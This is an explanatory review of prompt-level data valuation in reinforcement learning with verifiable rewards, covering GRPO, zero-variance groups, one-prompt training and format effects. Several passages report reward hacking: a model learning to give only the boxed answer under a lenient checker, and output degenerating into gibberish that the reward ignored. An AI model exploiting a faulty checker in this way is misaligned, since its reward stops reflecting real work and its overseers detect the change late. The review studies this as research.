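# Prompt-level data valuation in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

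## Verifiable rewards and the value of a prompt

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a way of improving a language model through practice on problems, such as mathematics questions, where a computer program can tell whether an answer is correct. The model attempts each problem several times, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes attempts like the right ones more probable. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents the final training stages of a family of open models. RLVR uses a checking function in place of the usual reward model, a second network that learns to predict which answers people prefer. In *Tulu 3*, the function gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The training set held about 30,000 problems: 7,473 grade-school word problems from GSM8K, 7,500 competition problems from MATH, and 14,973 instructions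 with constraints that a program can test.

A prompt is a problem of this kind together with its reference answer. Prompt-level data valuation tries to estimate how much a single prompt contributes to the trained model. This is useful in practice because the model must generate many answers to every prompt it trains on, which takes a lot of compute. A prompt's contribution is also puzzling, because *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) showed that training on one prompt can match the gain from training on a set of about 1,200.

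### One training step

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes a word problem that can serve as an example prompt: "Tim buys three dozen eggs at $0.50 each; how much does he pay?" The reference answer is 18. The model in training writes a group of responses, often eight, called rollouts. They differ because the model draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from its probabilities. A checker extracts the final answer from each rollout, compares it with 18 and returns a reward of 1 or 0. It checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a correct derivation. A strict checker can also reject a good answer. For example, the paper lists a response ending in 18.00 as a failure.

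The rewards now have to become a change in the model's weights. Most studies use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network of similar size to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO saves that expense by taking the group's own average as the expectation. Each rollout gets an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

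Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i. Suppose two of the eight rollouts end in 18. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. Two rewards lie 0.75 above the mean and six lie 0.25 below it, which gives a variance of (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625)/8 = 0.1875 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Each correct rollout therefore has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, and the eight advantages add up to zero.

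The update raises the probability of every token in the two right rollouts and lowers the probability of every token in the six wrong ones, in proportion to those figures. All the tokens in a rollout share one advantage, so an unnecessary step in a right answer is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. Right answers also get a larger advantage when they are rarer. If only one rollout had been right, its advantage would have been +2.65, which is useful if the model found a real solution and less useful if it guessed. The optimizer combines these changes over a batch of prompts, typically 128 or 256, while other parts of the algorithm limit how much one update can change the model. The updated model then generates new rollouts for the next batch.

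### Groups without a signal

If all eight rollouts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Such a zero-variance group adds nothing to the update through the reward, although it takes as much compute to generate as any other. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open large-scale training system, points out that the number of prompts in a batch that contribute through the reward keeps shrinking as training goes on. The system therefore samples more prompts than the batch needs and discards zero-variance groups until the batch is full. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, used the recorded solve rates of 215,608 problems in the Big-Math collection to calculate that 44% of groups of eight would have zero variance.

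Zero reward variance is a property of a group of attempts and only loosely reflects the prompt itself. If a model solves a prompt one time in twenty, all eight attempts in a group will fail about two-thirds of the time. Otherwise, the same prompt gives a usable comparison.

The qualification "through the reward" matters because the loss (the quantity that training minimises) usually has other terms. Wang and colleagues list a policy gradient term, which carries the advantages, and two terms that act whatever the rewards are: a KL divergence term, which penalises drift from a reference copy of the model, and an entropy term, which encourages varied output. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* tested the case where every attempt at a prompt earns the same reward. It used 190 MATH prompts that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open mathematics model, got right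 in either all or none of 512 attempts. When the model was trained on these prompts alone, the advantages vanished and the KL penalty dominated the update, which mostly kept the model near where it started.

*Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) compares several methods for extracting a signal from all-wrong groups. Some replace the zero advantage with one based on the model's own uncertainty or confidence, and others use solutions from a stronger teacher model. RL-ZVP, one of the first kind, raised a 0.8-billion-parameter model's score on language tasks only from 28.7 to 29.0. For methods without a teacher, it therefore remains a good approximation to say that unanimous groups provide no training signal.

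Partial credit can give a group variance even when none of its answers is correct. *Train at the Moving Edge* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of 0.1 for any answer that the checker can extract and 1.0 for a correct one. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a group of wrong answers split evenly between those the checker can extract and those it can't gets advantages of +1 and −1. An even split between right and wrong answers gets the same advantages, so the model is trained on formatting as strongly as it would be on correctness.

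### Why a prompt has no fixed worth

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate text that someone wrote or selected beforehand, and that text stays the same throughout training. An RLVR prompt contains a question and a short answer, and the model writes everything in between. *DeepSeekMath* describes supervised training as using outputs that people have selected, and GRPO as using outputs of the current model. The egg problem therefore produces different training text at step 10 than at step 500, and different text again for another model.

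A prompt's usefulness therefore changes during training. A prompt may start out too hard, pass through a stretch in which the model sometimes succeeds, and end up solved every time. *LEEPS* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a method for choosing prompts during training, keeps unanimous prompts in its pool for this reason. Wu and colleagues measured the change by sorting prompts into high, low and zero utility according to the size of the gradient each produced (the gradient gives the direction and strength of the change to the model's weights). A large fraction of prompts changed class between steps 500 and 1000. Prompts that looked promising based on results from the previous training window also produced smaller gradients than prompts that the researchers rescored with the current model.

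A score, then, is measured on one model at one time, and it is noisy if it comes from only a few random rollouts. In *DataFlex-RL*, a platform for comparing data selection methods, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) add that the score is endogenous because it depends on the policy (the model in training), which earlier selections have helped to shape.

Methods for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data were developed for fixed datasets. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains why this assumption fails in online reinforcement learning, where the model collects its own data as it trains. A training item affects the weights directly, and by changing them it also affects everything the model generates afterwards. The paper avoids dealing with this indirect effect by limiting its analysis to a single round of data collection and updating.

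Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, follow both paths over several rounds. In LunarLander, a simulated landing task, they found samples that looked harmful in the short run but helped in the long run, so a score computed immediately can misjudge a sample. Yet the indirect path seemed to contribute very little. On two simulated walking robots, an estimate that ignored it predicted the effect of removing data about as well as one that included it (rank correlations of 0.191 and 0.192 on one robot, and 0.218 for both estimates on the other). That comparison involved no language model and covered only two training rounds, which gives a feedback loop little time to build up, so it doesn't show how strong the loop becomes over a thousand steps of RLVR.

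Scoring a prompt also takes more computation than scoring a supervised example. A supervised example needs a pass or two through existing text, whereas a fresh score for a prompt requires generating rollouts first. In *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) timed both parts of a training step on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Generating the rollouts took about 320 seconds, and computing the update took about 36. Much of the work on prompt scores aims to avoid generating rollouts for prompts that will turn out to be useless.

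### Four things "value" can mean

*Standalone value* is the gain from training on a prompt alone. Measuring it is simple but laborious, since each prompt needs its own training run on a batch filled with copies of it, followed by a test. Wang and colleagues did this for a range of prompts. Standalone value can be negative. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* reports separate runs on ten easy, ten medium and ten hard prompts, and some of the hard prompts left the model worse than before training.

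*Marginal value* is the change in the result when a prompt is added to or removed from a training set. It can be close to zero for a prompt whose standalone value is high. If a set contains twenty near-copies of the egg problem, removing one should change almost nothing, even though any one of them might do well by itself. For online reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues define the marginal value of one use of one sample precisely: remove that use from a training run, replay everything after it, including the different data that the altered model would collect, and compare the two final models on a target of interest. The marginal value of a whole prompt would require removing every use of it. Measuring this exactly would take another training run for each prompt, and the difference would often be smaller than the difference between two runs with different random seeds.

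In practice, most selection methods use *the current size of the learning signal*, meaning how strongly the current rollouts would change the weights, regardless of direction. Wu and colleagues use the length of the gradient. Many others use the variance of the rewards within the group, which takes almost no extra computation once the rollouts exist. The section on reward variance explains its exact relation to the pass rate.

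However, a prompt that pushes the model strongly may still have little marginal value. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) compared filters based on two closely related definitions of prompt difficulty. One filter removed about 5.0% of the usable training signal and the other removed 27.6%. The researchers trained five models with each filter, and the results differed by less than one point of accuracy on held-out problems. The experiment could not reliably detect a gap that small, so it does not prove the filters equivalent, but it makes a close relationship between the amount of signal and the results seem unlikely.

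The last measure is *influence on a chosen target*, which can be positive or negative. Zhu and colleagues compare the gradient from a training prompt with the gradient from a set of test questions. If the two point the same way, training on the prompt should improve performance on those questions. (The formulas belong with the learning-impact scores.) A prompt's influence can differ between targets, so the same prompt can help with algebra and hurt geometry. Anyone who reports a prompt's influence therefore has to specify the target, which users of the other three measures often leave implicit.

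### Attribution, capability and disposition

An attribution is a claim about how much a prompt caused a property of the trained model, such as "Without the egg problem, the model would solve three fewer of these 500 test problems." This example is also a claim about marginal value, and a high score for the egg problem on one of the other measures would not by itself support it.

The property in that example is a capability, something the model can do. Most studies measure capability as accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on AIME, an American school contest. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so each problem changes the score by 3.3 percentage points. The models trained are mostly small open ones from the Qwen2.5 and Llama families, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

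A disposition is what a model tends to do across situations, such as rechecking its work or exploiting a faulty checker. In one of the harmful runs in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, the prompt was a geometry problem, and a rollout containing only the boxed answer, 40, earned the full reward. Over 58 training steps, the model acquired a habit of answering without showing any work, and its average response shrank from 510.7 tokens to 45.7.

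Accuracy on MATH500 also fell, from 65.0% to 48.4%, but the responses shortened first, and most of that shortening happened within 20 steps. Someone watching only the benchmark would have noticed the change late. They also couldn't have told from the score what had changed, because a model that has stopped writing out its solution steps can score the same as one that can no longer carry them out.

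An influence score can in principle target either a capability or a disposition. Hu and colleagues define one target for the total reward an agent collects and another for the probability that it takes a particular action in a particular situation. They used the second in a driving simulator to trace which training records led the agent to slow down behind another car. Total reward is close to a measure of capability, but the probability of one action captures at most a small part of a disposition, because an agent that slows down behind one car in one scene may still drive recklessly everywhere else.

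## Training on a single prompt

To measure standalone value, Wang and colleagues drew 1,209 problems at random from DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 mathematics problems, mostly from competitions. They trained on single problems from this pool and compared the results with training on the whole pool. For a one-prompt run, they copied the chosen problem until it filled a batch of 128. The model, usually Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, then generated eight rollouts for each copy, so every training step used 1,024 rollouts for the same problem.

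Runs on this model lasted up to 2,000 steps. The researchers saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model) every 20 steps and tested it on six math benchmarks: MATH500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023, Minerva Math, and OlympiadBench. Most of the scores they report come from the checkpoint with the highest average on these same benchmarks. Picking the best of up to 100 checkpoints this way slightly inflates the scores of every run, including runs on the full pool, and has the largest effect on runs with erratic scores.

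### The wind-pressure problem

To decide which prompts to try, Wang and colleagues trained the model on the whole pool for 500 steps. They then ranked the prompts by historical variance, which is how much the model's accuracy on each one varied between epochs. The number in a name such as π1 or π1209 is the prompt's place in that ranking.

The top-ranked problem, π1, is about the pressure of wind on a sail, which varies jointly as the sail's area and the cube of the wind's velocity. At 8 miles per hour, the pressure on 2 square feet is 4 pounds, and the task is to find the velocity that gives 32 pounds on 4 square feet. With P = kAV³, the first case gives k = 4/(2 × 512) = 1/256. The second case then gives V³ = 2048, so V is about 12.699. The reference answer in the pool is 12.8, which is slightly wrong.

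The untrained model usually gets every step before the cube root right. In 128 attempts, 57.8% of its answers were 12.7 or 12.70, 6.3% were 12.8 and another 6.3% were 13. If the checker accepts only 12.8, about one attempt in sixteen earns a reward. At that rate, a single group of eight attempts has a 59% chance of containing no success. Among 128 groups, about 52 would contain at least one, so the copies of the prompt provide ample training signal for the first update.

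The other prompt that did especially well, π13, is a geometry problem about a circle through three given points. Its label is exact, and the untrained model answered it correctly in 21.9% of attempts.

### How close one prompt comes to the full pool

Training on π13 raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH500 from 36.0% to 73.6% and its average over the six benchmarks from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on the full pool gave 73.6% and 35.9%, while the wind problem gave slightly lower scores of 72.8% and 35.0%. Training on π13 and the wind problem together gave 74.8% and 36.6%, about the same average as training on all 7,500 problems in the MATH training set (36.7%).

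A small part of these gains does not come from training. The downloaded model stores its weights in a 16-bit number format, while the training software saves them in 32 bits. When Wang and colleagues saved the untrained model in the 32-bit format, it scored 39.6% on MATH500 and 19.6% on average. Roughly a tenth of the improvement may therefore come from numerical precision. This does not affect the comparison between one prompt and the full pool, because both runs saved their models in the same way.

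The next table gives the six-benchmark average, in per cent, for five models. The four-prompt set contains π1, π2, π13 and π1209, and the sixteen-prompt set contains π1 to π16.

| Model | Untrained | π1 alone | Four prompts | Sixteen prompts | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | 36.0 | – | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 16.5 | 21.0 | 22.0 |
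| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 | – | 19.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 46.8 | 47.9 | 49.1 |

Training on π1 alone produced 95% and 87% of the full pool's gain on the two mathematics-specialised Qwen models. The share fell to 65% on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B and to 59% on the distilled model, which had already learned long-form reasoning by imitating the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model began to deteriorate after about 100 steps on one prompt, but kept improving for longer on four and sixteen prompts. The Llama results are harder to interpret because even the full pool added only 2.3 points and almost every run started to decline before step 200. It may therefore mean little that π1 and π13 together (21.0%) beat the full pool. Changing the algorithm mattered less than changing the model. Training on π1 with PPO instead of GRPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B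 to 33.8%, compared with 35.4% for the full pool.

The only direct test of selection in these experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training on the sixteen top-ranked prompts gave an average score of 42.5%, compared with 40.2% for sixteen random prompts from the same pool and 40.2% for π1 alone. This favours the ranking, even though the ranking came from a different, smaller model. But the comparison used a single random draw, and the 30-problem AIME 2024 accounts for more than half of the net difference. The random set did better on AMC 2023 and AIME 2025.

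Later papers differ on how few prompts are enough. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained on eight prompts sampled at random across difficulty levels. Once Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had learned those eight problems, it scored 1.1 points higher on the mathematics benchmarks than it did at the same step of a run on 2,048 prompts. *Resource-Efficient Reinforcement for Reasoning Large Language Models via Dynamic One-Shot Policy Refinement* (2026) reports that sixteen prompts nearly matched the full data on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model (69.8 against 71.8 on MATH), but that scores fell on every benchmark with eight. Any threshold seems to depend on the particular prompts and the training recipe.

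### Many prompts work, and the gains cross topics

π1 was not a lucky find. Wang and colleagues ran fourteen prompts individually on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, taking them from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking. Twelve raised the best MATH500 score by between 28 and 38 points. One of the twelve was π1209, the very last prompt in the ranking, which reached 72.2%. (The section on reward variance returns to how well the ranking predicts gains.)

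The choice among the twelve prompts still matters. The weakest, π7 and π11, reached only 64.0%, ten points below π1 and π13. Runs that improved for longer generally reached higher scores. π11 peaked at step 20 and π4 at step 80, whereas π1, π13 and π1209 all peaked after step 1,100.

The two exceptions were π1207 and π1208. The first has a wrong label (4/5 instead of 2/3) and the second is too hard, so the model almost never earned a reward on either. Training on them still raised the MATH500 score by 18 and 9 points, respectively. Something other than reward must have produced these gains, and the loss ablation below suggests a cause.

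A prompt's topic poorly predicted where the model would improve. Training on the geometry problem π13 raised accuracy on MATH500's algebra questions from 37.1% to 89.5% and on number theory from 24.2% to 83.9%, but on geometry only from 39.0% to 63.4%. Training on π11, a number theory problem, raised number theory accuracy to only 66.1%, compared with 82.3% after training on π605, a precalculus problem. If π13 had taught the model facts about circles, the gains should have been concentrated in geometry. A single problem also contains very little mathematics, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the base model already had most of the ability.

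Training on π13 alone also improved accuracy somewhat outside mathematics. On ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice questions from school science exams, it raised accuracy from 48.0% to 55.8%, while training on the full pool lowered it to 42.2%. On the harder ARC-Challenge, π13 raised accuracy only from 30.2% to 33.4%, and training on the full pool again lowered it, though slightly.

### After the model has learned its only problem

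When trained on a single problem, either π1 or π13, the model approached 100% training accuracy before step 100, but its test scores kept rising. With π1, the six-benchmark average rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540, and with π13 it rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Wang and colleagues call this continued improvement post-saturation generalization.

Wang and colleagues attribute the continued learning to accuracy never quite reaching 100%. A group of eight correct rollouts has no variance in reward, so its advantages are all zero. But the entropy term in their loss keeps the model's output varied enough to cause occasional mistakes. At 99.5% accuracy, about five of the 1,024 rollouts in a step would fail. Each failure in an otherwise correct group gets an advantage of −2.65, the negative of the lone success's advantage in the previous section, so a few mistakes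 can still move the weights. The measured policy gradient stayed above zero after step 100.

This explains the continued training but not why it helps on other problems. Wang and colleagues suggest that the prompt, once learned, acts as a check on exploration. The entropy term encourages the model to try new ways of writing solutions, and the policy gradient penalises any that lead to a wrong answer to π1. They present this as a hypothesis and leave a rigorous analysis to later work. Some evidence supports it. Without the entropy term, training on π1 brought little further improvement after step 150. Restoring the term added 2.3 points to the average, and sampling rollouts at a higher temperature, which makes them more random, added another 0.8. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) addresses the same concern in medicine, physics and code with a method for keeping output varied during few-prompt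 training.

Rahman and colleagues found much less improvement after saturation, which they define as the first step at which the training reward reaches 99% of its maximum. Their eight-prompt run on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B saturated at step 302, by which point it had gained 29.7 points on MATH500. The best later checkpoint added only 1.5 points. In their account, a model generalises when its training reward rises slowly, and one that masters the prompts quickly has mostly memorised them. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct saturated at step 55 and gained 10.8 points.

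The two studies' results are more similar than they appear. For π1, the late gain of 3.4 points is a fifth of the total, so most of its benefit also came early. π13 is the outlier, since more than half of its gain came after step 500. The loss may explain part of the remaining difference. The objective that Rahman and colleagues give has no entropy term, and Wang and colleagues found that late gains mostly disappeared without one.

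A saturated prompt, one the model has already mastered, may still have some value even in an ordinary training set. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) mixed saturated prompts with others in various proportions, applying Negative Rollout to the saturated ones and standard GRPO to the rest. This improved the average by 1.81 to 3.09 points over GRPO alone. With 40% of the data saturated, for example, the average rose from 37.97 to 39.78.

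The one-prompt runs eventually overfit. After about 1,400 steps on π1, or roughly 1.4 million attempts at the sail problem, the model's answers to it began to deteriorate. By step 1,860, they mixed the correct calculation with long stretches of unintelligible text in several languages and fragments of computer code. The final answer could still be right, so the reward did not penalize the rest. The same checkpoint wrote readable solutions to test problems and scored 74% on MATH500. As far as these benchmarks could detect, the damage was limited to the training problem. With π13, the breakdown came later, after about 1,800 steps.

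### What the loss and the label contribute

The late gains resemble grokking, in which a small neural network memorises its training data and, much later, suddenly starts to generalise. Grokking depends heavily on regularisation such as weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small. To find out whether one-prompt training works the same way, Wang and colleagues trained on π1 with different parts of the loss switched on. They also changed the reference answer while keeping the full loss. The scores below are each run's best on each test, in per cent.

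| Run on π1 | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No loss terms | 39.8 | 7.5 |
| Weight decay and KL penalty only | 39.0 | 10.0 |
| Entropy term only | 63.4 | 8.8 |
| Policy gradient only | 71.8 | 15.4 |
| Policy gradient, weight decay and KL penalty | 70.8 | 15.0 |
| Full loss, original label 12.8 | 74.8 | 17.5 |
| Full loss, label 12.7 | 73.4 | 17.9 |
| Full loss, label 4 | 57.0 | 9.2 |
| Full loss, a number the model never guesses | 64.4 | 9.6 |

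The policy gradient alone produces most of the improvement, and weight decay has no visible effect, which is evidence against grokking as the explanation. Small differences in the table mean little, because one percentage point on MATH500 is five problems.

The surprising row is the entropy term alone, which raised MATH500 accuracy by more than 20 points even though it ignores the answer. The gain came within about the first 20 steps, after which the output became random and accuracy fell to zero. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, ten steps of the entropy term raised MATH500 accuracy from 40.8% to 47.8%, compared with 45.8% from training on π1 with rewards. Wang and colleagues suspect that the term mostly fixes faults in how the model presents its answers, an explanation the next section examines. This would also explain the gains from π1207 and π1208, where rewards were nearly absent but the entropy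 term was still active.

The same explanation also fits the label results. Correcting the label from 12.8 to 12.7 changed almost nothing. With an unguessable number as the label, the model never earned a reward, so the run ended with the result that the entropy term alone would have produced. The wrong label 4 did more harm. The untrained model sometimes produces that answer, so training could reinforce those rollouts until the model answered 4 reliably. A wrong label is therefore more harmful when the model can reach it, because training then rewards bad reasoning.

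Wrong labels also hurt training on the full pool, but it takes many of them. With random errors in 60% of the labels, training on the pool still gave an average of 34.6%. With errors in 90%, the average was 31.2%, lower than from training on π1 alone, even though about 120 of the pool's labels were still correct.

In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues trained only on the cube root step of π1, using the prompt "Calculate ∛2048," because it was the only step the model often got wrong. The average reached 30.0%, five points lower than with the full problem, so the easy steps evidently contributed something. The researchers guess that a longer solution leaves the model more room to vary its approach. That would fit the role they give to exploration, but one pair of prompts isn't enough to confirm it.

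### What one-prompt training costs

Training on a single prompt does not save computation. A step on 128 copies of π1 requires as many rollouts as a step on 128 different problems, and the best checkpoints arrived at similar times, at step 1,540 for π1 and step 1,560 for the full pool. Wang and colleagues say that one-prompt training may need more computation than ordinary training. Finding π1 also took 500 steps on the full pool, so anyone following the method must first collect and label the large dataset that the single prompt is supposed to replace.

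Most of the prompts the researchers tried worked, so a practitioner could skip the ranking and pick one at random, at the risk of drawing one like π1208. The ranking also comes from a single model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and the researchers warn that π1 may not be the best choice for another.

One-prompt training offers a clean way to study data. Because no other prompt is present, any difference between two runs comes from the prompts or from chance.

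### A problem written for the purpose

The prompts so far all came from existing collections. In *One Sample to Rule Them All*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to write a better one and tested it on subjects well beyond mathematics. Their main model was the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has had no instruction training. As before, each batch held 128 copies of one prompt, but the model wrote sixteen rollouts per copy and training stopped after 140 steps. They used no KL penalty or separate format reward.

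They began with seven natural prompts, one from each category of the MATH training set, selected using the LIM score, which a later section explains. For the written prompt, they asked three strong models (OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) to compose problems that combine physics, chemistry and biology and have a whole-number answer. This produced about 500 candidates, and the reference answers came from solutions on which the three models agreed. Another model then listed the mathematical skills each problem requires, and the researchers kept the problem with the broadest range.

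The most successful prompt in the study, called Synthetic Prime, describes a DNA fragment of 11 base pairs under 400-nanometre light. The solver must find the minimum number of photons that could break every hydrogen bond in one molecule. This requires counting 30 bonds from the sequence, converting the energy per mole to energy per bond, and comparing the total with the energy of one photon. The reference answer is 2, but the constants in the problem give a ratio of 2.005, so two photons fall just short and the strict answer is 3. The label is therefore very slightly off, as it is in the sail problem.

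The model trained on Synthetic Prime averaged 30.8% across eight subject groups. Training on the 8,000 problems of MATH gave 19.5%, a selected subset of about 1,000 gave 25.0%, and the sail problem π1 gave 24.1%. The natural prompts ranged from 23.8% to 29.2%. A version of the DNA problem without the scientific setting scored 29.4%, and a version that kept the setting but supplied the intermediate results scored 26.6%. The calculation therefore seems to contribute more than the scientific setting.

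The margin over MATH depends a good deal on how the scores are averaged. The subject average gives the 100 computer science questions the same weight as the more than 1,100 mathematics questions. When Li and colleagues repeated both runs three times and averaged over benchmarks instead, Synthetic Prime led by 28.2% to 24.6%. This lead is well outside the spread between runs, but it comes entirely from multiple-choice tests, where the scores were 26.4% and 16.2%. The two were nearly level on questions with open answers (29.4% and 29.7%), and the full training set scored higher on MATH500, by 73.0% to 71.7%.

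Several of the multiple-choice scores are suspiciously low. GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, offers four options, so random guessing would earn 25%. The model scored 20.3% after Synthetic Prime and 11.9% after MATH. A model can do that badly only if it often fails to give a usable option or systematically prefers wrong ones. The untrained model scored 4.7% on a sample of MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, but 30.3% on the full test, a gap too wide to be sampling error. Synthetic Prime still led MATH on the full test, by 37.6% to 31.7%, but this lead was less than half as large as the one on the sample. Without a run that rewards only the format of the answer, it is hard to tell how much of the advantage comes from better reasoning and how much from better handling of multiple-choice questions.

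Synthetic Prime's lead over MATH may also be partly due to MATH training making the model worse. On Qwen3-8B, training on MATH lowered the multiple-choice average from 26.7% to 18.8%, while training on Synthetic Prime raised it to 37.3%. Synthetic Prime also scored higher on Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model in the study, with a subject average of 38.6% against 35.8% for MATH. It scored marginally lower than MATH on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and on OctoThinker-8B, a descendant of Llama, it scored only 13.8% across benchmarks, against 27.9% for MATH. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) likewise found that one-prompt training works only when the model is already strong at the task.

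A prompt's measured value can depend heavily on the choice of test. Training on one natural prompt, which asks for the area of a stripe painted around a silo, lowered the MATH500 score to 26.6%, from 54.8% for the untrained model. The same training raised the GPQA-Diamond score from 13.1% to 23.9%, the best result of any prompt on that test.

### Satellite images and programming

Köksal and Alatan (2025), in *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards*, extended the method to the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-2B. They chose prompts at random from 2,000 annotated satellite images covering three tasks: answering questions about a scene, classifying it, and drawing a box around a named object. The model received one reward for a correct answer and another for following the required format.

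Training on a single question-answering prompt raised the average on question answering from 33.1% to 57.6%, and on classification from 48.8% to 58.8%. Transfer between tasks was even more surprising than transfer between mathematical topics. One box-drawing prompt raised classification to 76.8%, above the 70.5% from training on all 2,000 images, but lowered box-drawing slightly, from the untrained model's 9.5% to 8.5%. One classification prompt barely changed the classification score but tripled the box-drawing score. The reward also covered format, and the untrained model rarely wrote out reasoning before its answer, so much of the transfer could come from learning the expected response format.

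Box-drawing improved with more prompts, reaching 51.7% with 128. Köksal and Alatan describe training on 128 prompts as matching or exceeding training on thousands. Their results support that on a test of general knowledge about satellite imagery, where the model scored 60.0% after training on 128 prompts and 55.8% after training on the 2,000 images. On the three tasks it was trained for, the model scored 7 to 10 points higher with the larger set.

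In competitive programming, a model can struggle to learn even a single prompt. *DRIVE* (2025) reports a run on four problems in which accuracy on one rose from 12% to 36.7% over 60 steps, while accuracy on another stayed at 12.5%. The model learned the first problem more slowly when trained on it alone than when trained on all four. These results cover only the training problems and do not measure test performance. They show that a prompt can be more valuable when trained with others than alone, which measuring its standalone value would not reveal.

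## What the single-prompt gain consists of

The one-prompt results suggest that training mostly brings out something the model already had, and the literature offers three main explanations for the gain. The model may have learned to finish its answers in the expected form, to use existing skills more reliably, or to recall test problems from pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text. All three may contribute, and their proportions matter for valuing prompts, because a gain that almost any prompt would produce is not evidence that a particular prompt is good.

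### Answers in the expected form

The model is instructed to put its final answer in a box, using a LaTeX command. Untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B does this in only 60% of its responses to MATH500. To find out how much of the improvement comes from fixing this, Wang and colleagues repeated their training with a format reward of 1 for any response from which the checker can parse a final answer, right or wrong, and 0 for the rest. The table compares the results with those of several other controls, in per cent. The last column is the average over the six mathematics benchmarks.

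| Treatment of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 6.7 | 17.6 |
| π1 as a worked example, no training | 59.0 | 8.3 | 25.5 |
| Entropy term only, 20 steps on π1 | 63.4 | 8.8 | 25.0 |
| Format reward, full pool | 65.0 | 8.3 | 28.7 |
| Format reward, π1 | 65.4 | 8.8 | 29.2 |
| Correctness reward, cube root step only | 65.4 | 9.6 | 30.0 |
| Correctness reward, π1 | 72.8 | 15.4 | 35.0 |
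| Correctness reward, full pool | 73.6 | 17.1 | 35.9 |

Training on the sail problem, π1, with the format reward recovers 80% of that problem's gain on MATH500 and two-thirds of its average gain. Wang and colleagues report the remainder in their conference abstract as 8.6 points on MATH500 and 7.0 on average, but those figures match the difference between the geometry problem, π13, and the format run on the full pool. The difference between π1 and its own format run is 7.4 points on MATH500 and 5.8 on average. The full pool's gain divides in much the same way, so a large format component is not specific to training on one prompt.

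On AIME 2024, the format reward recovers only about a quarter of π1's gain. This makes sense, since formatting an answer correctly doesn't help with a problem the model can't solve.

"Format" is a slightly misleading word for what changed, because much of what the format reward teaches is probably to stop and give an answer. The untrained model wrote few correct answers outside the box. When Wang and colleagues had a larger model, QwQ-32B, judge whether each response contained the right answer anywhere, the untrained model's accuracy was 35.8%, almost the same as the 36.0% from the rule-based grader. Its main problem was that about 40% of its MATH500 responses ended in repetition, which can keep a response from reaching an answer. The figure was about 20% for the 7-billion-parameter version and only 2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which may be one reason the Llama model had so little to gain.

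Most of π1's accuracy gain came while the share of boxed responses was rising. In the first 60 steps, the share of MATH500 responses with a boxed answer rose from 59.6% to 97.4%, and accuracy rose from 36.0% to 69.8%. By step 1,860, accuracy had reached 74.0%, although the share of boxed responses had slipped to 94.2%. The boxed answers also became more accurate, even though they now included answers to problems the model used to leave unfinished, which were probably harder. At most about 60% of boxed answers were correct at the start (36.0/59.6), and at least 72% were correct at step 1,860, even if every response without a box was also right.

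The gains from the twelve successful prompts in the previous section look fairly similar when measured from the untrained model, but they differ widely when measured from the format run. Four of the prompts (π4, π7, π11 and π606) scored between 64.0% and 65.6%, no better than a reward for parseable answers, while the best two scored about 74%. Nearly all the difference between prompts is in the nine or so points above the format level.

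The cube root prompt belongs near the bottom of that range, since training on it gave only 0.4 points more on MATH500, and 1.3 more on average, than training on the full pool with the format reward. If π1's value came from its hardest step, this prompt should have kept most of that value.

### What the model does without being trained

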